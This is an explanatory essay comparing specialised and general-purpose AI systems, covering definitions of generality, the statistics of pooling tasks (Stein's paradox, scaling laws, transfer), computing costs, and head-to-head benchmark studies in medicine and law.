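# Specialised and general-purpose AI systems: what each offers outside users and the developers who build them

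## What makes an AI system specialised or general, and for whom

A specialised AI system does a few well-defined tasks for its users, such as forecasting the weather or checking whether two photographs show the same face. A general system takes requests for many different tasks, usually in ordinary language. Most AI products used to be specialised. Engineers chose a task, gathered examples labelled with the right answers and trained a model to reproduce those answers. Large language models changed this. They learn from very large amounts of text and can then draft, translate, summarise or write computer code on request. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have become the form of AI that most people encounter.

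Whether breadth in an AI system is good depends partly on whether one is its developer or an external user. A developer is the organisation that trains the system and decides who may use it and how. An external user is a person, firm or government that uses a system it neither built nor controls. For example, a hospital that rents access to a chatbot is an external user, and the company that trained its model is the developer. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that external users do better with specialised systems, though they grant that a general one may suit whoever controls it. By "non-human entities" they mean organisations as well as software.

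### What to count

Counting a system's purposes is an unreliable way to measure its generality, because the count depends on how broadly the person counting defines a purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that translates posts on a social media platform. Its purpose could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", the technical name for predicting the next fragment of a text, which a language model does at every step. All three descriptions are accurate. Under the broadest description, the translator looks very general, but by the same reasoning a routine that encrypts messages looks even more general, since a great many kinds of software rely on it. Under the narrowest, the translator has a single purpose.

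Revenue is no better as a measure of generality. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a leaked document according to which OpenAI and Microsoft privately tied "general" intelligence to the revenue a system brings in. They point out that, by that standard, Aladdin, the software the investment firm BlackRock uses to manage assets, would be more general than any language model.

Under their own definition, a system is general if external users can ask it to perform many tasks. To count the tasks, they look at the system's application programming interface (API), the list of requests that other software can send to it. They admit that this is not fully rigorous, because one function on the list can be much broader than another. They don't count what the system does internally, so a recommendation engine with trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, is specialised if it only provides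 recommendations to outsiders. They compare such an engine to a large firm that sells one service and still needs accountants and a personnel department.

Counting the functions in an API can make a language model look specialised when users can apply it to thousands of tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves give a model that outsiders can reach only through next-token prediction as an example of something specialised and complex. But a user can call that one function repeatedly to get an essay, a translation or a computer program. The definition works only if one counts what users can ask for rather than the number of entry points.

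*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects that "general purpose" is a misleading marketing term, because a language model will return something for any prompt, and judging whether the answer is useful takes a lot of knowledge of the context. The paper is right that counting every request a system accepts overstates how general the system is. A fairer count would include only the tasks it performs competently, a condition that is also in the EU AI Act's legal definition of general-purpose AI. But the description "far from general purpose" no longer fits the best current models.

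Another approach classifies a system by what it could be adapted to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, class AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose AI, although both deal only with biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks. For example, a model that predicts the structure of proteins can also help to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them, and to design certain peptides. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, use AlphaFold as their textbook case of narrow AI. The two descriptions can both be right, depending on who is using the model. A laboratory that submits a molecule and receives a predicted structure has a one-task tool, while a research group with the skill and access to adapt the model can use it for a much wider range of tasks.

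Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw a related distinction between AI that can already do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. They too want the field to specialise, but they argue from performance, because a system that spreads finite resources over more tasks has less for each. They don't consider who depends on whom, so their argument can support the claim that narrow tools work better but has no bearing on whether those tools make their users safer.

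Even with a definition, people disagree about how to classify cases. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents can call on, used a simpler distinction than the one between specialised and general AI systems. A language model labelled the tools as narrow-purpose (fetching data from one service, for instance) or general-purpose (browsing the web), and six human experts then labelled 100 bundles of tools each. Agreement was 72%, but only 0.3 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

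### Four things sold as specialised AI

The word "specialised" covers at least four kinds of product, and a few terms help to tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build a general model in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but no specific purpose. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data from one task or field, such as a large collection of radiological images, and takes much less computing power. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that others can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot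 then recall it. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's own service.

Some specialised models are trained from scratch on one field rather than adapted from a general model. One is AIFS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its engineers pre-trained the current ensemble version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, for 300,000 steps on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. They then fine-tuned it for 7,900 steps on more recent data, mostly the centre's own analyses. Fine-tuning therefore does not always mean adapting a general model. The upgrade went live on 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System*, and anyone can download the weights. The new version also predicts ocean waves and more conditions on land, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. As with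 the social media example, it is unclear whether these additions count as new tasks or as more outputs from the same forecaster.

A specialised system can also be made by fine-tuning a general model. Google's TranslateGemma models translate between 55 languages and, according to the *TranslateGemma model card*, build on Gemma 3, the company's family of open-weight general models. Their specialisation is partial. *TranslateGemma*, Google's release announcement, reports that the models keep Gemma 3's ability to handle images and became better at translating text inside pictures without extra training for it.

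TranslateGemma is also an example of a distilled small model. Its training text included machine-generated translations, and The Decoder's *Google's new open TranslateGemma models bring translation for 55 languages* describes the process as distilling knowledge from Gemini, Google's larger flagship, into the smaller models. A model can easily be both fine-tuned and distilled, because the first term describes what the developer started from and the second describes whose answers the model learned to copy. Distillation can take little data, and Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But it always requires somebody to have built a more capable model first.

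The last kind is a general model behind a narrow interface. For example, one company designs a customer service chatbot, and another company's general model produces the answers. Kerry and Mishra observe that such chatbots increasingly use general models to sort and retrieve information as well as to converse, tasks that used to need separate models. To the customer, the chatbot does one thing, but the company that runs it has changed only the interface to a general model.

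The chatbot is specialised on the definition that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer, since its users can ask it for only a few things. Other researchers classify a system by its underlying model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the classification depends on how a model learned, and that a general model fine-tuned to make one kind of prediction is still general. Relins and Birks (2026) go further in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on AI in policing. They argue that every product built on a general model inherits its learned bias, open-ended output and fluent but unreliable explanations, and that tailored packaging can give "the appearance of a narrow, purpose-built alternative".

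Relins and Birks's unit of analysis is more useful to a buyer who worries about reliability or dependence, while the interface matters more to one who wants to know what staff or customers can do with the tool. The chatbot can be both specialised and general because it has two layers of external user. The customer uses a specialised system, while the company that runs the chatbot uses somebody else's general one.

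### The argument and the evidence it needs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues start with the case against specialisation. The best-known complaints do not apply to software, because they are that repetitive work bores people and damages their health. The sociologist Georges Friedmann called such work "work in crumbs". Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Firms often gain from vertical integration, or owning several successive stages of production. A statistical result called Stein's paradox also gives reason to expect that learning from many datasets together works better than learning from each alone.

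Their positive case draws on several fields. Larger models that learn from more varied data are harder to defend against attack. Engineers build complicated systems out of small parts with defined jobs so they can test each part alone and limit its access. In trade theory, even a weaker producer is worth trading with if it concentrates on what it does comparatively well. Company towns, where one employer ran the housing, shops and schools, did not last. The points about security and engineering apply directly to software, but the company town is an analogy and offers little help in deciding whether a hospital should buy one AI tool or six.

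They also limit their own thesis by warning that a tool fitted too tightly to one setting may fail outside it. They call this "hypertelia", a term from biology for an organ that has grown so far that it hinders the animal. They list translation, email drafting and content recommendation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. A translation tool therefore only half meets a definition under which a specialised system's services should be few and well specified, because its services are few but hard to specify. They propose specifying who decides what the tool should do and by what procedure, as a constitution does for laws.

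The part of the argument that concerns who benefits comes down to four steps:

1. Specialised tools serve external users better than a general system does.
2. Relying on one general system is a risk to external users.
3. Generality may still suit whoever owns the system, because it can bring autonomy and resilience.
4. So the right choice differs between the owner and the external user.

Most of the paper deals with external users. It discusses owners only in a few sentences at the end of a passage on economics. The authors remark there that a country in a tense geopolitical period may have security reasons to bring production in-house, and that more generally "it could be in a given system's best interest to seek generality". They add that others may not gain from depending on such a system, and they restrict their own case to external uses. They give no data for these remarks. "System"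 here seems to cover states and firms as well as software, so applying the point to the owner of an AI model requires a small but natural step of interpretation.

Showing that specialised tools serve outside users better would require comparing them with general systems on the same work and including the cost of buying and maintaining several tools. The Decoder reported that the 12-billion-parameter version of TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, had an error score of 3.60, against 4.04 for a general Gemma 3 model more than twice its size. This is fair evidence for specialisation within one family of models, but it doesn't show how the small translator compares with the strongest general model a user could rent, and the answer may change with each new release. Ease of testing also matters. Relins and Birks point out that when developers fix the task in advance, they can measure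 error rates and break them down by ethnicity or age, though they concede that narrow systems in criminal justice still have a poor record.

Testing the claim about risk requires a record of how often general systems failed, changed or became unavailable, how much users lost, and how quickly they could move elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email service, in which the links between Microsoft's services could expose even customers who used only some of them. This supports a concern about integration, but the service was a cloud suite, not an AI model. The evidence would also have to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of relying on a single supplier, because a hospital with one irreplaceable tool for reading scans is also dependent, however narrow the tool. Comparing cases with the same number of suppliers, where only the breadth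 of what they sell differs, would settle the question.

It is hard to show that generality itself gives owners autonomy, because ownership, size and money might do the same. A company that owned twenty specialised systems might be just as hard to cut off. Any gain also has to be weighed against the cost of building a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

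The conclusion follows only if the two interests conflict, and they might not. A developer's gains from generality could reach users as lower prices or better answers, and a user who downloads an open-weight model takes on some of the owner's position. A developer can also keep a general model for itself and sell narrow interfaces to it. If generality is measured by the number of tasks on offer, the owner then has a general system and the customer has a specialised tool, as the argument recommends, but the customer still relies on the developer's general model.

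## Why one model trained on many tasks can beat many narrow ones

Developers have a good reason to build one general model even if they plan to sell only narrow products based on it, because a model that learns from many tasks at once can make fewer total errors than separate models that each learn from one task's data. Statisticians proved a version of this for simple measurements in the 1950s, and even El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the statistical argument very compelling.

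### Stein's paradox

Suppose someone wants to estimate p unrelated quantities, such as the depth of a river, the number of passengers on a bus route and the boiling point of a solvent, and has one noisy measurement of each. Let y be the list of measurements. Each measurement equals the true value plus an independent random error with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and known variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which gives a total expected squared error of pσ².

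In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein showed that one can always do better when there are three or more quantities. He and his student Willard James published this formula in 1961:

estimate = (1 − (p − 2)σ² / ‖y‖²) · y

Here ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, normally a number between 0 and 1, which pulls them all towards zero. With only two quantities, the factor is 1, so the measurements stay the same.

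Shrinking helps because random error spreads the measurements out too much. On average, the sum of their squares exceeds that of the true values by pσ², and shrinking removes some of this excess, as the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* explains. Shrinking also biases the estimates toward zero, but *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) notes that the fall in random scatter is larger than the added bias. When σ = 1, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* proves that the total error is exactly p − (p − 2)² · E[1/‖y‖²], where E means the average over many repetitions. The subtracted term is positive whenever p is at least 3, so shrinking lowers the total error whatever the true values are.

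The size of the gain depends on the true values. An estimator can shrink towards any chosen point instead of zero, and its error falls as the true values get closer to that point, according to *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016). So the guarantee covers unrelated quantities, but a large gain needs either related quantities or a good guess about where they lie. Efron and Morris tried Stein-type estimates on baseball averages, toxoplasmosis rates and a problem in statistical testing, and more than halved the error each time.

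By the theorem, a general estimator can have a lower total expected error across tasks than using each measurement as it stands, whatever the true values are, though its error on a single task can be higher. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this in a way that is easy to misread. They write that for any specialised estimators, one for each set of data, there is a general estimator with a lower expected error, which could suggest that every task gains. The theorem also doesn't cover every specialised estimator. For example, if all the true values happen to be zero, no method can beat always guessing zero.

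### Ten tasks, one of them unusual

In an example with ten tasks, nine of the true values are 0, one is 5, and each is measured once with noise of standard deviation 1. Estimating each task separately gives an expected squared error of 1 per task, or 10 in total. With the James–Stein formula, the total is 10 − 64 · E[1/‖y‖²], where y is the vector of ten measurements. E[1/‖y‖²] is about 0.0318 here, so the total is about 7.96, roughly a fifth lower.

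The same algebra gives the error of any task i as 1 − 16 · E[1/‖y‖²] + 96 · E[yᵢ²/‖y‖⁴]. The last term is larger for a task that contributes more to the sum of squares. For an ordinary task it is about 0.10, so the error is 1 − 0.51 + 0.10 = 0.59. For the unusual task it is about 2.19, so the error is 2.68. The formula's estimate of the unusual value averages 3.8, while the true value is 5.

| Expected squared error | Separate estimates | James–Stein, unusual value 5 | James–Stein, unusual value 20 |
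|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine ordinary tasks | 1 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| The unusual task | 1 | 2.68 | 1.19 |
| All ten together | 10 | 7.96 | 9.84 |

The formula harms a moderately unusual task more than an extreme one. The harm is greatest, at about 2.9, when the unusual value is a little under 4. At 20, the sum of squares is so large that the formula hardly changes anything, and both the gain and the harm nearly disappear.

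A developer who serves all ten users cares about the total, but each user cares only about its own row of the table. Pooling helps a hospital whose patients resemble everyone else's, but a clinic for a rare condition may do worse than if it had relied on its own records. The clinic can't tell this from the developer's average score, so it has to measure the error on its own cases.

The same pattern appears in the baseball example in *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, which covers 18 players from the 1970 season. In 1,000 simulations, shrinkage gave better estimates for 14 players and worse ones for the two best and two worst hitters. For Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077. According to the chapter, the stakes would be higher if the 18 cases were new cancer drugs. A simple compromise is to keep each estimate within one standard deviation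 of its own measurement. This reduced Clemente's error to 0.056 and kept most of the group's gain.

A large neural network is much more flexible than a formula with one shrinkage factor and can learn exceptions if its training data contains enough of them. So the lesson from the example applies mainly to users whose needs are unusual and rare in the training data.

### Scaling laws

Developers also have an empirical reason to train large models on a great deal of varied data. They measure a language model's "loss", which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss falls predictably as developers add computing power, data or parameters, according to the history in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). These regularities are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic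 form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, data or parameters, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results.

The exponent α is small, so reducing the loss takes a large increase in model size. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many. These figures are consistent only if the floor is zero. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor makes the exponent look much smaller than it is, so the part of the loss that can be reduced shrinks faster than 5% per doubling. The laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can train small models and forecast how a very expensive one will perform.

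In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found in the Chinchilla study that model size and training data should grow together. By their analysis, large models of the time such as GPT-3 had been trained on too little data for their size. Later work mostly refines these findings. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that standard language models still follow approximate power laws over the range of compute it tested. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the laws from next-word loss to the quality of generated answers, which is closer to what users care about. One of its methods gave stable estimates from models that used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the target model.

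El-Mhamdi and colleagues say scaling laws show that learning from all sorts of data drives performance. That goes further than the formula, which accounts for the quantity of data but not its variety. A model trained only on legal documents would also improve with scale. Variety matters because very large models need more data than most fields produce. Weather forecasting is an exception, with decades of global records to learn from, but finance may not produce enough. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) recount in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that Bloomberg's model, trained mainly on financial text, beat GPT-3 on financial tasks but then lost to the larger and more general GPT-4.

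El-Mhamdi and colleagues also suggest that scaling laws may be an instance of Stein's paradox. The resemblance is loose, because Stein's theorem is about how best to combine a fixed set of data, while scaling laws describe what happens when developers add more data. Neither explains why learning one task should make a model better at another.

### Transfer between tasks

Transfer is when training on one task improves performance on another. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, work out when to expect it in a simple case. Each of m tasks is to estimate a value from n measurements, and the random error in each measurement has a variance of 1. Estimating each value separately gives a squared error of 1/n. Merging all the data into one estimate cuts the error to 1/(mn) if the true values are identical. If they differ by about δ, the error is roughly 1/(mn) + δ².

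With ten tasks and 100 measurements each, separate estimates have an error of 0.01, and merging the data could cut it to 0.001. But merging stops helping once the tasks differ by more than about 0.095. With 10,000 measurements each, that limit drops to about 0.0095. So users with little data of their own have the most to gain from merging, and users with a lot of data can lose from it even when their needs differ only slightly.

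Duan and Wang give each task its own estimate but add a penalty for moving away from a common centre. The penalty weakens as the task's own data grows. Apart from a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, the average error matches the better of the two approaches, and each task's error stays comparable to what it would be using only that task's data. This is safer for an unusual user than the James–Stein formula, though the proof covers simple statistical models rather than systems like ChatGPT.

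Training one neural network on many tasks risks "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for the model's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models deal with this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They offer this as evidence for specialisation, which it is within the model. But the user still sees one general system, so it is also evidence that developers can offer breadth without making every task share all the same parameters.

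Transfer can also change how a specialised field should use extra computing. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. For models trained from scratch, the best use of extra computing was a balance between a larger model and more data. After pre-training on a different set of jets, the balance shifted strongly towards more data. Because both datasets contained jets, the result is little evidence about transfer between unrelated tasks.

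Transfer also explains why adapting a general model to a field is easier than broadening a narrow one. A general model has already learned things that many fields need, such as grammar and common facts, mostly from unlabelled text. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system needs this kind of generic knowledge to specialise in many directions. In Duan and Wang's terms, the general model provides the centre, so fine-tuning only has to learn how the field differs from it and can work with a small dataset.

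A medical scan reader offers almost no starting point for building a legal assistant, because its parameters encode what tumours look like and almost everything a lawyer needs would have to come from new data. Extending a specialised model gets easier the more the old and new tasks share. For example, researchers have adapted protein-structure models to design peptides.

### Who pays for the computing

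El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise two objections to the statistical case for generality. One is that it ignores computing resources, which a general estimator may need far more of than specialised ones. They give the example of science, where researchers have organised themselves into specialised communities. The objection doesn't apply to the James–Stein formula, which needs only one extra sum, but it clearly applies to large language models.

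Science is a weak comparison, because every new scientist has to spend years learning, while a developer can train a model once and copy it almost for free. The training cost is fixed, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. If F is the training cost, N the number of users, r the cost of answering one request and q the number of requests each user makes, then

cost per user = F/N + r · q

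Suppose a general model costs $300 million to train and has 100 million users, while a narrow one costs $3 million and has 10,000 users. Training then costs $3 per user for the general model and $300 per user for the narrow one.

Running costs favour the narrow model, because users can't share the cost of answering each request. If the general model costs 1 cent per request and the narrow one 0.1 cents, the narrow model becomes cheaper for anyone making more than 33,000 requests. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* cites work by Sardana and colleagues (2024) showing that a smaller model trained for longer can be the better choice when demand is high. The computing objection is therefore strong for a call centre that handles millions of similar requests and weak for a small firm that asks a few varied questions a day.

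A general model can attract a much larger budget than a specialist because many more people pay for it. This cost sharing also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a specialist wins because it spends finite resources on fewer tasks. Their argument holds if both models have the same budget.

Each buyer bears some costs. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple chat window hides complexity without removing it, and that much of the work moves to the buyer's engineers, compliance staff and data managers. A bank that uses a general model still has to check its answers and connect it to the bank's records. Narrow tools need checking too, but a bank with six of them has to check each one. A developer's lower costs don't guarantee lower prices, since the developer decides how much of the saving to pass on.

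The other objection is that the pooled data may be private or poisoned, meaning an attacker has planted harmful examples in it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a general estimator can combine details from different sources to identify people whose names were removed. They also point out that fake accounts have gained enormous influence over what billions of people see through recommendation systems that learn from similar users.

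Duan and Wang's method tolerates a modest share of corrupted tasks, but it needs data sorted by task, and text collected from the web isn't. A hospital that trains a model only on its own records avoids sending them elsewhere, but it loses the gains from pooling records, which are largest for the hospitals with the fewest.

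## How specialised and general systems compare on the same work

In direct tests from 2025 and 2026, neither specialised nor general AI systems consistently do better. General models do best on exam questions, while specialised products often do better when an answer has to cite authoritative sources. Fields that work with measurements rather than text, such as weather forecasting, still mostly use dedicated models. Many of these comparisons come from companies with an interest in the result or depend on their cooperation, so it matters who chose the questions and who paid the graders.

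In the first years of large language models, the newest general model usually overtook specialised ones. GPT-4 outperformed Bloomberg's financial model, and *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes a similar reversal in medicine. Med-PaLM, a medical adaptation of the 540-billion-parameter general model Flan-PaLM, did well on medical questions. GPT-4 then scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, without any extra medical training. It used Medprompt, a prompting method that changes only the instructions a model receives.

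### Medicine

Two studies from June 2026 tested OpenEvidence, a specialised product, against leading general models and reached opposite conclusions. OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions and gives references for its claims. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use it.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how closely answers agree with those of expert clinicians. The scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

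| System | Type | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, at 14 points or more. But the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. Three AI models graded the answers, and AI graders may favour answers that resemble their own.

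In response to the reviewers, the team added 100 real questions from doctors. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system wrote it. The general models again scored higher, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who had no part in the study, told Spichak that this test was the most compelling part of it. She also expected the general models to have an advantage in such ratings because they write more fluently.

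OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal requires. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the test with real questions, because the researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

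Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. In their own specialties, 149 practising US physicians judged pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. Each system's result is its "win difference", the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

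OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points on accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, OpenEvidence's margin falls to 9.6 points. Its largest lead, 38.8 points, was on the quality of its sources.

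OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid the 149 who finished. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among non-users. None of the authors works for the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Answer length influenced the ratings, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its win.

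A more serious weakness is that the physicians recorded their preferences without having to check the facts. They spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.23 and 0.38 out of 1 on most criteria, and only 0.09 on which answer was easier to verify.

The two studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues note that the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. If doctors already send each system the questions it handles well, both results could be right.

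The choice of questions can't fully explain the two studies' different results, because both teams used HealthBench. The general models won when AI models graded the answers, but when physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions for Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 14.1 points. The newer general models in the second study should have done better against OpenEvidence, although OpenEvidence may also have improved in the meantime. The grading probably accounts for some of the difference. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Even so, the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best.

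A third comparison covers Chinese medicine and has no obvious commercial sponsor. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. Clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals helped build the 1,536 test items and broke each expected answer into separate points, with a passage from a guideline or textbook supporting every medical claim. A system's score is the share of points it earned, and any answer containing a dangerous error earned none.

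All ten systems correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions on guidelines, so those questions barely distinguished them. The systems differed on 852 written cases that stated the clinical question, and on 365 real laboratory reports in which the system had to identify the problem itself.

| System | Type | Written cases (rank) | Laboratory reports (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | Medical | 0.658 (1) | 0.374 (2) |
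| OpenEvidence | Medical | 0.363 (7) | 0.447 (1) |
| Kimi-K3 | General | 0.442 (4) | 0.345 (3) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | General | 0.453 (2) | 0.252 (7) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 0.448 (3) | 0.213 (9) |

The medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall with scores of 0.563 and 0.449, but OpenEvidence was only just ahead of the general model Kimi-K3, which scored 0.446. Baichuan-M4's lead was larger on the written cases in obstetrics and gynaecology, where it scored 0.533 and no other system scored above 0.262. On laboratory reports, however, it was the worst of the ten systems at recommending what to do next, and GPT-5.6-sol was the best.

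The scoring measures how a product presents its answers as well as what it knows. To earn some of the points, an answer had to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the question asked only for an interpretation of the case. A general model could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the rule on the grounds that a doctor needs to be able to check where a recommendation comes from. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital.

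These studies compare products, and nobody outside the companies can tell how specialised the products are. TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which base models they use or how they train their systems. Either could be a general model with a medical library and careful instructions. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's success to engineering and customisation for its users, so their result is better evidence for specialised products than for specialised training.

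The studies also don't show whether any of these tools improves patients' health, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of them does. Some doctors use both specialised and general tools. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

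### Law

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has run the best-known comparisons in law. Its first report covered four legal products on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The report didn't include a general product, and readers' most common request was to add one.

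Vals AI added ChatGPT to its next report, *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. It put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms wrote the questions and model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and how easily a colleague or client could use the answer 10%.

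The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products did slightly better than ChatGPT overall, but both averaged 80% on accuracy. ChatGPT was more accurate in five of the ten types of question and tied in another, so a buyer who cared only about correct answers would have had little reason to choose one kind over the other. The legal products did better on sources, where they scored 6 points higher on average. Sources counted for 40% of the overall score, so this gave the legal products 2.4 more points overall.

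The legal products often search only their own databases, which makes their citations more reliable but can leave them out of date. ChatGPT searches the open web, and it cited better sources on the one type of question that needed the latest information. It was also the only participant whose scores didn't fall on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these, too small a sample for a firm conclusion. Counsel Stack and Midpage together failed to answer seven questions because of technical faults.

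The products missing from the results are a bigger problem. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis, which owns one of the largest legal databases, had already withdrawn its Lexis+ AI from the first report. The published comparison therefore leaves out some of the companies with the most private material, which should be a specialist's greatest advantage. Vendors can also withdraw when they do poorly, which could make specialists look better than they are. Vals says at least one participant is also its customer.

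*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the company's researchers, instead compared thirteen frontier models, the most capable general models of the time, and gave each the same web search, case-law search and document tools. It had 413 questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and all its cited authorities were valid. This standard is closer to what a lawyer needs, since one invalid citation can make an otherwise good answer unusable. Giving general models a case-law search also removes much of the practical difference between them and a legal product.

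Specialised and general systems have each won comparisons on contract work. In a September 2025 study, seven legal products and six general ones drafted contracts for 30 tasks. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, ahead of all seven legal products, with 73.3% of its drafts judged reliable, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). The best human lawyer reached 70%, a difference of one draft.

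A specialised product won a narrower test, according to its maker. LegalOn, which sells contract review software, reports in Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026) that it ranked first on all 21 types of contract provision. Its Elo rating, which predicts how often one competitor will beat another, was 87 points above the next system's and more than 400 above the best GPT model's. On the usual scale, a lead of 87 points means winning about 62% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. LegalOn credits the software around its model, which organises the review the way a lawyer would. That explanation is plausible because a fixed list of provisions is easier to engineer for than open-ended drafting, but LegalOn is assessing its own product.

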